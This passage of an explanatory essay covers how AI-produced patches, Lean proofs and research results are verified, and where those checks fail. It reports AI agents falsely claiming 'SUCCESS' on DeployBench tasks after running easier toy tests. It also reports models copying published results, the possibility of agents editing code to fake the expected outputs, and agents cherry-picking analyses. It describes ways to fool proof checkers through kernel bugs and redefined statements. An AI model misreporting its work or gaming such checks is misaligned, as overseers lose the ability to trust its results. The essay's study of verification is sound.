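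Meta tested AutoPatchBench on a simple patch generator, using models that are now well out of date. With Llama 4 Maverick, the generator produced 73 patches that compiled and stopped the original crash. Ten minutes of further fuzzing eliminated 29 of them. Security experts reviewed the remaining 44 and judged only five correct. Those five passed the comparison, but so did seven wrong patches.

The comparison raised precision from 11% (5 of 44) to 42% (5 of 12), but most accepted patches were still wrong. It rejected none of the five correct patches, but with so few to test, the false rejection rate could be as high as 45% under the zero-failures bound. This result is therefore not enough to dismiss Shen and colleagues' objection.

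PatchBench's checks are more accurate, but they still miss some incomplete fixes. Manual review found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed every check only partly fixed the underlying flaw. They passed because the inputs never exercised the parts of the program where the patches went wrong. Counting them as failures would lower Codex's success rate from 59% to about 55%.

More fuzzing would catch some of these, but it can't rule them all out. The bound on the failure rate from a test with no failures also doesn't cover an attacker who chooses the inputs.

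Checking a patch requires running it. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *PatchEval* that a patch can closely resemble the official fix yet leave the flaw exploitable, or look quite different and still be correct. They also found language models unreliable as judges, because they often missed syntax errors and relied on superficial similarities. Their benchmark therefore relies mainly on running a security test and the project's functional tests. The best system they tried repaired 53 of 230 flaws.

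The checks that work best need a reference patch or a hidden test, and neither exists yet when an agent fixes a new bug. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched and unpatched programs on harmless inputs, which would expose a patch that deletes a feature or rejects valid data. But a correct patch may also change the output on such inputs. In mruby, the unpatched program can give wrong answers without crashing, so this comparison would flag the developers' own fix. Somebody who knows what the program should do has to decide which output is right.

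## Rechecking a mathematical proof

A mathematical proof can establish a general claim, which no number of passing tests can do for a patch. Take the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It is true for n = 0. It is also true for n + 1 whenever it is true for n, because

(n + 1)² + (n + 1) = (n² + n) + 2(n + 1)

and the last term is even. By the rule of induction, these two facts establish the claim for every n. A reader has to check only one case, one line of algebra and one use of a rule, even though the claim covers infinitely many numbers.

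A *formal proof* is a complete version of such an argument, written in a language that lets a computer check it against the rules of logic. Anyone with the file can rerun the check, and the result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how they found it.

Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding one. Someone looking for a proof must choose each step from a vast number of possibilities, most of which lead nowhere. A finished proof file already contains those choices, so the checker only has to confirm that each step follows. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work, according to Hales (2026) in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Mathlib, the main library of formal mathematics for the Lean proof assistant, contains nearly 300,000 theorems by more than 700 contributors.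 One program rechecks all of it in about 100 seconds, according to Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

Very long proofs are harder to recheck. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard tried to compile it and quickly ran out of memory, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

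### The kernel and its axioms

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs, and Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Most of Lean's code is there for convenience, such as *tactics*, small programs that fill in routine steps. None of this code has to be correct, because every proof must pass through the *kernel*, a small program inside the proof assistant that accepts or rejects each step. If a tactic has a bug or a language model produces a wrong step, the kernel should reject the result. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide by ammkrn, explains that the kernel is small and separate so that people have much less code to trust.

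An *axiom* is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Lean has three standard axioms, all uncontroversial in ordinary mathematics, but any file can add more. Someone could declare the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept the proof because the conclusion follows from the axioms in the file.

### Lean's ladder of checks

Lean's reference manual describes increasingly strict checks. Which one is needed depends on whether the proof's author might be trying to mislead, and the manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

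The first check is a pair of blue check marks in the editor. They mean that Lean's kernel has accepted a proof of this theorem, given everything else in the file and its imports. This rules out a gap in the proof itself, but not in an earlier theorem it relies on, which may still contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

The check marks also depend on software outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them next to a nonsensical proof of the theorem. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, not in the kernel's logic, and the firm found it while testing a code-review tool with GPT-5.6.

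The second check lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Lean treats "sorry" as an axiom, so the list reveals missing proofs as well as invented axioms. It also reveals any calculation where Lean ran compiled code and accepted the answer without the kernel repeating it.

A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean builds it, and such a program can add a theorem to Lean's records without sending it to the kernel. The third check, a tool called lean4checker, catches this by replaying the stored proofs through the kernel.

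Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* demonstrates the differences with seven tiny files, all of which compile. One contains an honest proof, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and one appears to prove that 1 is prime. Listing the axioms exposes two of the six misleading files, and replaying the proofs exposes a third, which had skipped the kernel. The other three pass every automated check, including one by a second kernel, because they change what the statement means.

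### Comparator, step by step

Building a malicious file can compromise the computer before lean4checker replays the stored proofs, and lean4checker also trusts the format of those proofs. The strictest check in the manual is *comparator*, which the Lean team built to judge AI-written proofs in competitions. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers also uses it.

 As Lean's *Comparator* describes, it works like this:

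1. A trusted party writes a *challenge* file that states the theorem, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and lists the permitted axioms. The claimant supplies a *solution* file with the same theorem and an actual proof.
2. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, where code can write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder.
3. A separate program, also in a sandbox, exports the results as plain data. Comparator avoids loading Lean's own compiled files because an attacker could tamper with their format.
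4. Outside the sandbox, comparator confirms that the theorem and every definition used in its statement are the same in both files.
5. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the exported proof through the kernel.

This means the claimant doesn't control the starting state, the permissions, the instrument or the statement of success. For example, if the challenge uses the ordinary plus sign, a solution that redefines it will fail at the fourth step.

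Some challenges leave part of the statement for the solver to fill in, which can let a solver pass without answering the question. The documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false and requires a proof of the answer. A solver can enter "the Riemann hypothesis" as the answer and then prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator accepts this, so the documentation requires another verifier, possibly a person, for every challenge that has a part to fill in.

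Comparator also relies on the sandbox and the kernel. The reference manual describes a version that uses only Lean's official kernel. Its newer documentation describes an optional second kernel, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. With both switched on, both kernels would have to accept a false proof for it to pass.

### A false proof that passed two kernels

A *soundness bug* lets a kernel accept a proof of a false statement. One such bug is enough to make any theorem provable, since everything follows from a contradiction. Early in 2026, researchers using Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, and two in nanoda. In March, de Moura wrote that each bug in Lean's own kernel had been caught by at least one independent kernel.

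That claim was tested over the summer. On 22 July, the Lean team fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean 4.32.1 release notes (2026), exploiting it required running malicious code in the same process as the kernel, so the bug didn't affect comparator.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. The disproof was false, even though it contained no "sorry" and both the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda accepted it.

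De Moura explains the cause in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). Lean users can define new kinds of data, including nested ones, such as a tree in which each node holds a list of smaller trees. To process a nested definition, the kernel builds a simplified copy of it. If the definition had a parameter that its data never used, the kernel left that parameter out of the copy and never checked it. Someone could put an invalid expression in the parameter and derive a contradiction.

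Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated bug. When an expression extracted one field from a record, nanoda didn't verify the name of the record's type. The false proof contained an expression that exploited nanoda's bug, in the place that the official kernel skipped.

On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. The Lean team posted a fix within an hour and released it the same day. Unlike the bug from the week before, this one could be exploited even through comparator, according to the Lean 4.32.2 release notes (2026). An up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof, because its developers had fixed their own bug about a week before the report. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

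More kernel bugs followed. OpenAI used its own models to help the Lean team search for them, and the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026) and Lean 4.33.1 (2026) list the fixes.

| Fix released | Fault in the official kernel | Did nanoda accept it too? |
|---|---|---|
| 28 July | An unused parameter escaped checking | Yes, in a week-old version |
| 10 August | Six further mistakes, not all of them soundness bugs | No |
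| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | No |
| 21 August | The kernel let some malformed expressions past a safeguard | Yes |
| 21 August | A counter could overflow and corrupt memory | No |

De Moura's claim from March may still be literally true. The Lean team believes that a third kernel, lean4lean, would have rejected the false August proof that nanoda accepted. But lean4lean had the Collatz bug, because its developer had copied that part of its design from the official kernel. So someone who ran only one extra kernel could have accepted a false proof, whether they chose nanoda or lean4lean.

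A low correlation between two kernels' errors doesn't help much here either. The two bugs behind the Collatz disproof were unrelated, and a random mistake would almost never have triggered both, but the proof was built to trigger them.

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof after a kernel accepted it. Paulson would rather have a smaller kernel. Lean's kernel handles nested definitions itself, whereas Isabelle derives them from a few basic principles, so a mistake in the code that derives them can't produce a false theorem. Paulson acknowledges, though, that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

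Two days after Paulson's post, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all six mistakes OpenAI had found by then. This is good evidence that a second kernel can catch the first one's errors. It doesn't quite answer Paulson, because those errors came from a deliberate bug hunt and not from a false proof someone had put forward.

By October, Lean 4.35.0 came with four additional kernels, and a single command could rerun a proof through all of them. Under close human supervision, Claude wrote a formal proof that one of these kernels, con-leche, can't accept a contradiction as long as ordinary set theory is consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, so the argument is slightly circular. A compiler bug could also still make the running program differ from the one in the proof. To reduce that risk, the Lean team translated con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation follows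 the same checking algorithm.

One proof project already exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says the current way of running external kernels doesn't scale to that size.

### When the theorem isn't the intended one

Even when several kernels accept a proof, they establish only the formal statement, which may not mean what readers think it means. The last three of Sonny's files passed this way. For instance, a file could redefine the plus sign to add two numbers and then add one more. "2 + 2 = 5" would then be true of the new operation, and every kernel should accept it.

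Ordinary definitions can cause the same problem. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, used this to build a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal statement required only that the sum of two primes minus the target be 0, so 3 and 3 work for every even target from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks run by an online version of comparator. Karazoupis separately tested 999,998 targets, and 3 + 3 was the right answer for only one.

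Karazoupis did this on purpose, but people also do it by accident. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a collection of mostly open problems in Lean, lists subtraction that stops at 0 among the causes of its own mistakes. Another is that Lean's natural numbers include 0. Buzzard gives a plausible two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that is false for this reason, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Anyone would notice that mistake as soon as they tried to prove the theorem, because nobody can prove a false statement in a sound system. The Goldbach mistake is more dangerous because it makes the statement easier to prove. A successful proof is therefore evidence that the formal statement isn't too strong, but not that it is strong enough.

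Several groups have measured how often formal statements are wrong. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues spent ten months writing 50 statements by hand, and reviewed each one in depth. When they then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for errors, the models found mistakes in 11 statements (22%), which the researchers confirmed and fixed. In seven other cases, the formal statement was faithful but the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption; one theorem, for example, failed only when the number of variables was zero.

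The 22% remained after experts had reviewed the statements, so the rate before any review was presumably higher. But those statements are of recent research results, and simpler mathematics may be easier to state correctly. In *M2F* (2026), a human expert audited machine-written statements from textbooks and found none that needed correcting. In *Formal Conjectures*, a collection of 3,604 statements, maintainers had merged 511 corrections by October, or about 14% if each correction concerned a different statement.

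The audit by Browning and colleagues shows that models can find errors that people miss. Even so, *M2F* doesn't treat a model's approval as a guarantee, because the model that reviews a statement may misread it in the same way as the model that wrote it.

The description of a correct formal statement can still be inaccurate. *The Footprint Moved*, from the website Artificial Wasteland, reports a check of the site's own 26 Lean files. Six kernels accepted all of them, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved.

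### A verified program with two faults

Proofs about software have the same limits. lean-zip is a version of zlib, a widely used data compression library, written in Lean with a proof that the code is correct. Its promoters stressed that the proof covers every possible input.

Further testing nevertheless found two faults. One allowed a denial-of-service attack, in which a hostile input makes a program unusable. It was in a part of the program that had no specification, so there was nothing to prove. The other was a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proofs assumed that the runtime worked correctly.

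Neither fault contradicts the proof. But a user who wants a compression program that is safe to run needs more than a proof about the compression code, and has to find out what the proof does not cover.

### The AI proofs of autumn 2026

Machine checking settled some of the AI results of autumn 2026 more completely than others, largely because some statements take less reading to understand. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the statement of the theorem takes only one. Once the proof compiles and passes the stricter checks, a mathematician who knows Lean can confirm in minutes that it proves the intended theorem.

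The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. It lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including 26 exceptional ones called the sporadic groups. The company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library written by AI. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence against many possible mistakes. If one of the sporadic groups were defined wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, which would make the theorem false and so unprovable.

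In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Its models had worked on each result for an average of three hours, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). By Buzzard's count, 290 of the results came with Lean code, but in about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. That leaves about 252 papers, or 35% of the total, in which the code could establish the main result.

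OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code always covered a paper's main theorem, and the partial results can be substantial. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. The accompanying Lean code proves only a corollary later in the paper. Buzzard calls this an impressive achievement in its own right, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" would think that the kernel had checked the conjecture.

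For many of the papers, nobody had yet systematically compared the formal statements with the written ones when Buzzard wrote in November. Buzzard had no reason to expect the comparisons to fail. OpenAI's repository contains challenge files for comparator, but OpenAI supplied both those and the proofs. Comparator can confirm that a proof matches its challenge, but somebody else still has to confirm that the challenge states the paper's theorem.

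The papers without Lean code need ordinary refereeing. OpenAI has retracted three of them because of a sign error, the kind of mistake a kernel would catch.

A formal proof can also establish a theorem without confirming the written argument for it. In September, OpenAI announced a proof, with a Lean version, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI that translates an argument into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it may repair or replace a faulty step.

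The theorem still holds if the kernel checked a different proof from the written one, because any valid proof of the right statement is enough to establish it. But mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it can't rely on the kernel's check, since it didn't cover that argument.

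## Reproducing a scientific result

Most scientific claims can't be proved from axioms and checked by a proof kernel. Anyone who doubts a study of whether tutoring raises test scores has to repeat some of the work, and how much they repeat determines which mistakes they can find.

A *rerun* runs the original code on the original data, which makes it a kind of replay. A *rebuild* uses new code, written from the paper's description, on the same data. A *reanalysis* applies other reasonable methods to the same data, and a *replication* tests the claim on new data.

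| Check | Mistakes it can expose | Mistakes it repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Missing files, code that doesn't run, published numbers that the code doesn't produce | Bugs in the code, a poor choice of method, bad data |
| Rebuild | Bugs in the code, steps the paper leaves out | A poor choice of method, bad data |
| Reanalysis | A finding that depends on one choice of method | Bad data, including errors made while preparing it |
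| Replication | Bad data, a finding that arose by chance | A flaw in the study's design, if the new study copies it |

### A bug that survives a perfect rerun

Suppose eight pupils take a test after four of them had tutoring. The tutored pupils score 60, 62, 64 and 90, and the others score 66, 68, 70 and 72. Both groups average 69, so the tutored pupils did no better on average.

The authors' script, however, first joins the scores to a log of tutoring sessions that has one row per session. The pupil who scored 90 attended three sessions and the other three attended one each, so the joined file contains the 90 three times. The script then calculates the tutored average as

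(60 + 62 + 64 + 90 + 90 + 90) / 6 = 76

and the paper reports that tutoring raises scores by seven points.

Anyone who reruns the script will get a difference of exactly seven points. A clean environment doesn't help, because the bug is in the submitted code. A reanalysis of the joined file can miss the bug too. Comparing medians instead of averages gives 77 for the tutored pupils and 69 for the others, which seems to confirm the finding. But someone who writes new code to compare the average scores of eight pupils, as the paper describes, will find no difference.

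The rebuild works as a check only if it starts from the original scores. If the authors share only the joined file, new code may well average the same six numbers. A second programmer could also join the files wrongly in the same way, since people who work separately often make the same errors.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between the claim in a paper and the artefact that a computer runs. It gives the example of code that uses a different subset of the data, so its output is correct but about something else. In the tutoring study, the claim is about eight pupils, but the code analyses ten rows.

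Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, examined 110 recent articles and found coding errors in about a quarter of them, including large numbers of duplicated observations. They point out that such errors can be present even when a rerun reproduces every published table. The true share is probably higher, because only about 30% of the articles came with both the raw data and the code that prepared it. Some teams also rewrote the analysis in different statistical software, and in 23 attempts they found major differences for three studies and minor ones for ten.

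### How often published results pass

In April 2026, *Nature* published four large projects that together cover all four checks. Hundreds of researchers took part, and almost all the papers they examined came from the social and behavioural sciences.

Miske, Abatayo and colleagues, in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, drew a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Most could not be rerun. The authors' data were available for only 146 papers (24%), and 122 of those also had code available. The researchers could reconstruct the dataset from original sources for another 37 papers. They tested 145 papers.

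They called a result precisely reproduced if every statistic matched the paper, and approximately reproduced if every statistic was within 15% of the published value. For p-values they allowed a difference of up to 0.05. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. So a published p-value of 0.04 could come out as 0.08 and still count as approximately reproduced, even though the new result is not significant.

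Brodeur and colleagues used a less exact standard. They counted published results as reproduced if running the authors' files produced them, even if they first had to repair broken file paths or install missing software. The articles they tested came from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code, and the reproduction teams chose most of the articles themselves, so the success rate is probably higher than for research in general.

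In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 datasets to at least five analysts, who reanalysed the data to test the original claim however they thought best. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner and colleagues (2026) tested claims from 164 papers on new data.

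| Check | Project | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Miske and colleagues, about 83 papers | At least approximately reproduced | 88% (75% precisely) |
| Rerun | Brodeur and colleagues, 110 articles | Published results came out | 85% |
| Rebuild of the code | Miske and colleagues, about 22 papers | At least approximately reproduced | 73% (43% precisely) |
| Rebuild of the dataset and the code | Miske and colleagues, about 40 papers | At least approximately reproduced | 38% (11% precisely) |
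| Reanalysis | Brodeur and colleagues, 2,695 significant estimates | Still significant, in the same direction | 72% |
| Reanalysis | Aczel and colleagues, 504 reanalyses | Analyst reached the original conclusion | 74% |
| Replication | Tyner and colleagues, 164 papers | Significant, in the same direction | 49% |

The table's rows describe different papers, and authors who share their code may also be more careful, so the table doesn't establish that 15% of papers have bugs that a rerun misses and a rebuild catches. A failed rebuild can also be the checker's fault, especially when the paper doesn't describe every step. Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose original results they could not reproduce, so their sample had already passed one check.

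The high success rate for reruns also applies only to the few papers that can be rerun. Of the original 600 papers, 122 had both data and code. If 88% of all 122 passed, that would be about 107 papers, or 18% of the 600.

The definition of success matters just as much for reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues found that 74% of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% found nearly the same effect size. In 34 of the 100 studies, all the analysts reached the original conclusion. That figure depends heavily on the number of analysts per study. If each of five analysts independently had a 0.74 probability of reaching the original conclusion, all five would reach it in only 22% of studies.

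Tyner and colleagues applied 13 definitions of a successful replication, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest figure comes from pooling the original data with the new data, so the original result counts towards its own confirmation. The lowest comes from requiring the original effect to fall within the range the new study supports. A new study can fail that test by finding a real but much smaller effect, and many did find smaller effects, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

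Small samples don't explain most of the failures. The median replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. Some decline was inevitable, though, because the researchers selected only positive results, which are more likely than others to have been exaggerated by chance.

Even the type of new data can matter. When the teams in Brodeur and colleagues' project added new data, such as later waves of the same survey, 87% of the significant estimates held up. This is much higher than the 49% that Tyner and colleagues found, but the papers in Brodeur's project were newer and from more selective journals, and the 87% is a share of estimates rather than papers.

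### Why more analysis doesn't settle it

A test can show that a software patch is wrong, but no program can calculate the true effect of tutoring. An analyst who tries another statistical method on the same data gets another estimate and still has to decide which one to believe.

Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, show how easily an agent can exploit the choices available in an analysis. They gave two agents the same American health survey and told both to use only defensible methods. One agent had to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Each could choose which people to include, how to weight them, which factors to adjust for, and how to define the outcome.

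Both agents succeeded. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 points lower). The second found a score 0.005 points higher for the same increase (interval 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher).

The second analysis found no evidence of a relationship, but its interval is wide enough to include the first agent's estimate, so it didn't rule out the relationship that the first agent reported. A reader who saw only one of the reports would probably misjudge how settled the question is.

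A rerun would confirm both reports exactly, and so would a rebuild if each agent described its method accurately. Neither check would show how many other analyses each agent could have reported, or why it chose the one it did. Human researchers can also choose which analysis to report, but an agent can try hundreds with almost no effort.

One defence is to fix the method before the agent sees the data, so that it can't choose the definition of success afterwards. Fa and Culjak suggest having agents try to refute each claim and publishing those attempts alongside it. This should expose findings that depend on one convenient choice. Showing that vitamin D reduces depression would still require an experiment that changes people's vitamin D levels, because depressed people may have low levels from spending less time in the sun.

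Experiments are much harder to repeat than computer programs. A trial that follows patients for a year takes another year to repeat, and a tissue sample the original laboratory used up can't be tested again. Of 1,500 papers eligible for replication, Tyner and colleagues started work on 198 and finished 164. They were limited by money, access to equipment and whether researchers with the right expertise were interested.

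A replication is also never an exact copy. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that showed people material about President Obama. A new study could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country, depending on why the original study used Obama. If the results differ, the original researchers can reasonably argue that the new study tested a different claim, an objection that doesn't apply when someone reruns a proof of concept unchanged.

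### Agents that set up a rerun

Rerunning a paper's code is often difficult because the software it depends on has changed since publication. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can set up that software. An agent receives a paper, its code and a fresh cloud computer, and has to install everything that one of the paper's experiments needs. The 51 tasks come from papers on AI, computer systems and scientific computing published between 2008 and 2025. The researchers first got every experiment running themselves.

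When the agent stops, a hidden program runs a short version of the experiment on the agent's computer and checks the output. Pass rates were 51% for GPT-5.3-Codex, 47% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 27% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, 12% for Grok-4.20 and 8% for GPT-5.4-Mini. Stronger models have come out since.

The five models failed 181 of their 255 attempts. In 102 of those failures, the agent itself decided that it had finished, and in 60 of these it had written "SUCCESS" in its notes. At most 73 attempts ended in a true report of success, so at least 45% of the success reports (60 of 133) were false.

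The agents had usually run a test, but it was often easier than the real task. One paper introduced AdaLoRA, a more efficient way of adapting a language model to a new task. GPT-5.3-Codex installed the AdaLoRA library, tried it on a toy model and reported success. The actual experiment failed at once because it needed another library that the agent hadn't installed. The toy test couldn't have revealed this because it didn't use that library.

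The hidden check is much weaker than a full rerun. For AdaLoRA, it trains the model for three steps on 64 examples and confirms that the expected files appear. A pass therefore shows that the experiment can run, but not that it reproduces the paper's accuracy.

The check also runs on a computer that the agent has prepared. This is unavoidable because a working computer is what the agent claims to have produced. But in principle an agent could edit the experiment's code so that it writes the expected files without training anything. Hiding the check makes this harder because the agent doesn't know which files the check looks for.

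### Agents that rebuild an analysis

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the results of 48 papers in economics and political science. Human researchers had already verified that each paper's original code reproduced its results.

A language model first extracted a description of each paper's methods, without the results, and blank copies of its tables. The agent received these along with the data and had to write code to fill in the tables. It never saw the paper, the original code or the published numbers. In early versions of the experiment, the models could see the results and often copied them.

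The original files stayed on the same computer, outside the folder the agents were allowed to use. To catch cheating, the researchers scanned every file path and web address the agents had opened, and looked for numbers typed into the code instead of calculated from the data. They inspected suspicious runs by hand and repeated any in which information had leaked.

Most of the important numbers in these papers are *coefficients*, which estimate how much one quantity changes with another. Across seven combinations of model and agent software, 78% to 91% of the rebuilt coefficients had the same sign as the published ones. Always guessing "positive" would have matched 68% of the signs. With the best combination, GPT-5.4 and the open-source tool OpenCode, more than 80% of the coefficients fell inside the published 95% confidence interval, and 43% were within 2% of the published value.

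These percentages leave out coefficients that the agents never produced. The best combination produced 81% of the 5,149 coefficients, so it got the right sign for about 74% of the full set.

To explain the mismatches, Kohler and colleagues had another agent compare the rebuilt code with the original. The most common cause was an incomplete or incorrect description of the analysis in the paper, followed by mistakes by the agents. One paper, for example, didn't explain how its dataset coded political parties. Claude Code took party 100 to be the Democrats, while OpenCode correctly guessed 200. Human programmers would have had to guess too. Because a language model classified the causes, the share of mismatches attributed to each is only approximate.

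The study only partly shows whether an agent like this would be a good checker of new papers. Every paper had passed a rerun, so rejecting one because of a mismatch would usually have been wrong, although many mismatches did expose a real gap in the description. The study included no papers with known errors, so it doesn't measure how often a rebuild would expose an error.

The agents were also inconsistent. Claude Code and GPT-5.4 each rebuilt 20 of the papers three times. The overall quality of their tables was fairly stable, but between two runs by the same agent, about half of the coefficients differed by more than the paper's own margin of error. One failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Several rebuilds that agree with each other but not with the paper would be a better reason to look for a bug, though the agents might all have misread the same vague sentence.

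Claims by AI developers often lack the necessary details as well. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury (2026) examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers and asked whether an outsider could verify each one using only what the developer had released. An outsider could verify 21% of them, or about 13 claims. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and no access to the materials needed to repeat it. The other 79% may well be true, but outsiders have to take them largely on trust. These figures depend on Chaudhury's own scoring system.

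### When an agent claims a discovery

An agent that does research may report a result of its own, such as a faster program or a better recipe for a chemical. Another party can test whether the program is faster without learning whether the agent's research contributed to it. The agent may have run 87 experiments and then written a program that the same model could have written on its first attempt.

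Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, propose the Discovery Certification Protocol to separate these questions. The organisers fix the task, the model, the budget and the scoring rules before the agent starts. The result then goes through up to three tests, which they call gates:

1. An evaluator scores the result on sealed data that the agent hasn't seen. The result has to beat a simple baseline by a margin fixed in advance.
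2. Fresh agents try to reach the same score. They run the same model with the same budget and starting information, and they receive any web pages that the original agent read, but not its history or any new measurements. If one of them gets within a small tolerance of the score by any valid method, the claim fails.
3. Pairs of agents continue from the same saved point. In each pair, one agent receives the true results of its experiments and the other receives neutral messages. The true results have to improve the agents' performance by a margin fixed in advance. This gate is optional.

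In one test, the agent studied four on/off choices in the analysis of a dataset about yachts, which give 16 combinations. The agent started with the results for two combinations, measured eight more, and predicted the last six. Its completed table of results scored 0.768 out of 1 for how well it showed the effect of each choice. A fresh agent needed at least 0.718 to count as matching it. Ning and colleagues ran 96 fresh agents, and the best scored 0.464.

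They calculate the zero-failures bound at 99% confidence instead of 95%, which gives

1 − 0.01^(1/96) ≈ 4.7%

None of the 96 attempts in the first test matched the result, so a fresh agent under the same conditions would probably match it less than 4.7% of the time. A second test, with radar data, also had no matches in 96 attempts, so the same bound applies.

Some fresh agents might still be able to match the result. If one in a hundred could, all 96 would fail with probability 0.99^96, or about 38%. The bound applies only to the DeepSeek model and the budget in the test, and a stronger model might not need the measurements. The test also doesn't show that the result is new to science, which the protocol leaves human scholars to judge.

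The zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because the task made a match very unlikely. The evaluator copied the eight measurements directly into the original agent's table, so ten of its 16 entries were measured values. The fresh agents had only two measured values and had to guess the other 14 entries. Their failure shows that the measurements were necessary, but not that the original agent chose or interpreted them especially well. Ning and colleagues did include a case that fails the second gate, a packing puzzle for which a fresh agent found two valid solutions.

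Another limit is that a result can pass the second gate even if the original agent got lucky. When Ning and colleagues let new agents take their own measurements, only 9 of 30 reached the original score on the yacht data and 16 of 30 on the radar data. This may not matter to someone who wants to use the result, since the completed table is just as accurate either way, but the 9 in 30 should matter much more to someone who wants to use the agent for similar work.

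None of the 30 agents that received neutral messages reached the score on either dataset, but both tests were inconclusive at the third gate. For the radar data, the 99% interval for the improvement ran from 9 to 78 percentage points. The true results therefore very probably helped, but the rules required a lower end of at least 30 points. For the yacht data, the interval included zero. Two simpler tasks, tuning a database and controlling a simulated chemical process, passed all three gates.

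Ning and colleagues ran all of these tests themselves, so none of the results has a formal certificate. Under the protocol, a certificate requires an independent authority to approve the question beforehand, hold the sealed data and countersign the outcome. Anyone can already rerun the program that turns the saved records into a decision. That would expose a mistake in applying the rules, but not in the records, which come from the people making the claim.

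## Actions that cannot be run twice

Unlike an analysis, a payment cannot be repeated harmlessly, because the money would move again. A second attempt to delete a file fails because the file is already gone, and a second copy of a message annoys the recipient. Some payment services let a caller attach a unique key to each request. If the same request arrives again with the same key, the service returns its original response without paying twice, which is closer to looking up a record than to repeating the payment.

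### Looking up the result

To read back a sent message, the checker looks in the recipient's mailbox. The agent's own "sent" folder is weaker evidence because the agent may be able to edit it and because a sent message may never arrive. Expecting a read-back may also discourage an agent from making false claims, and there is a hint of this in tau2-bench's telecom results.

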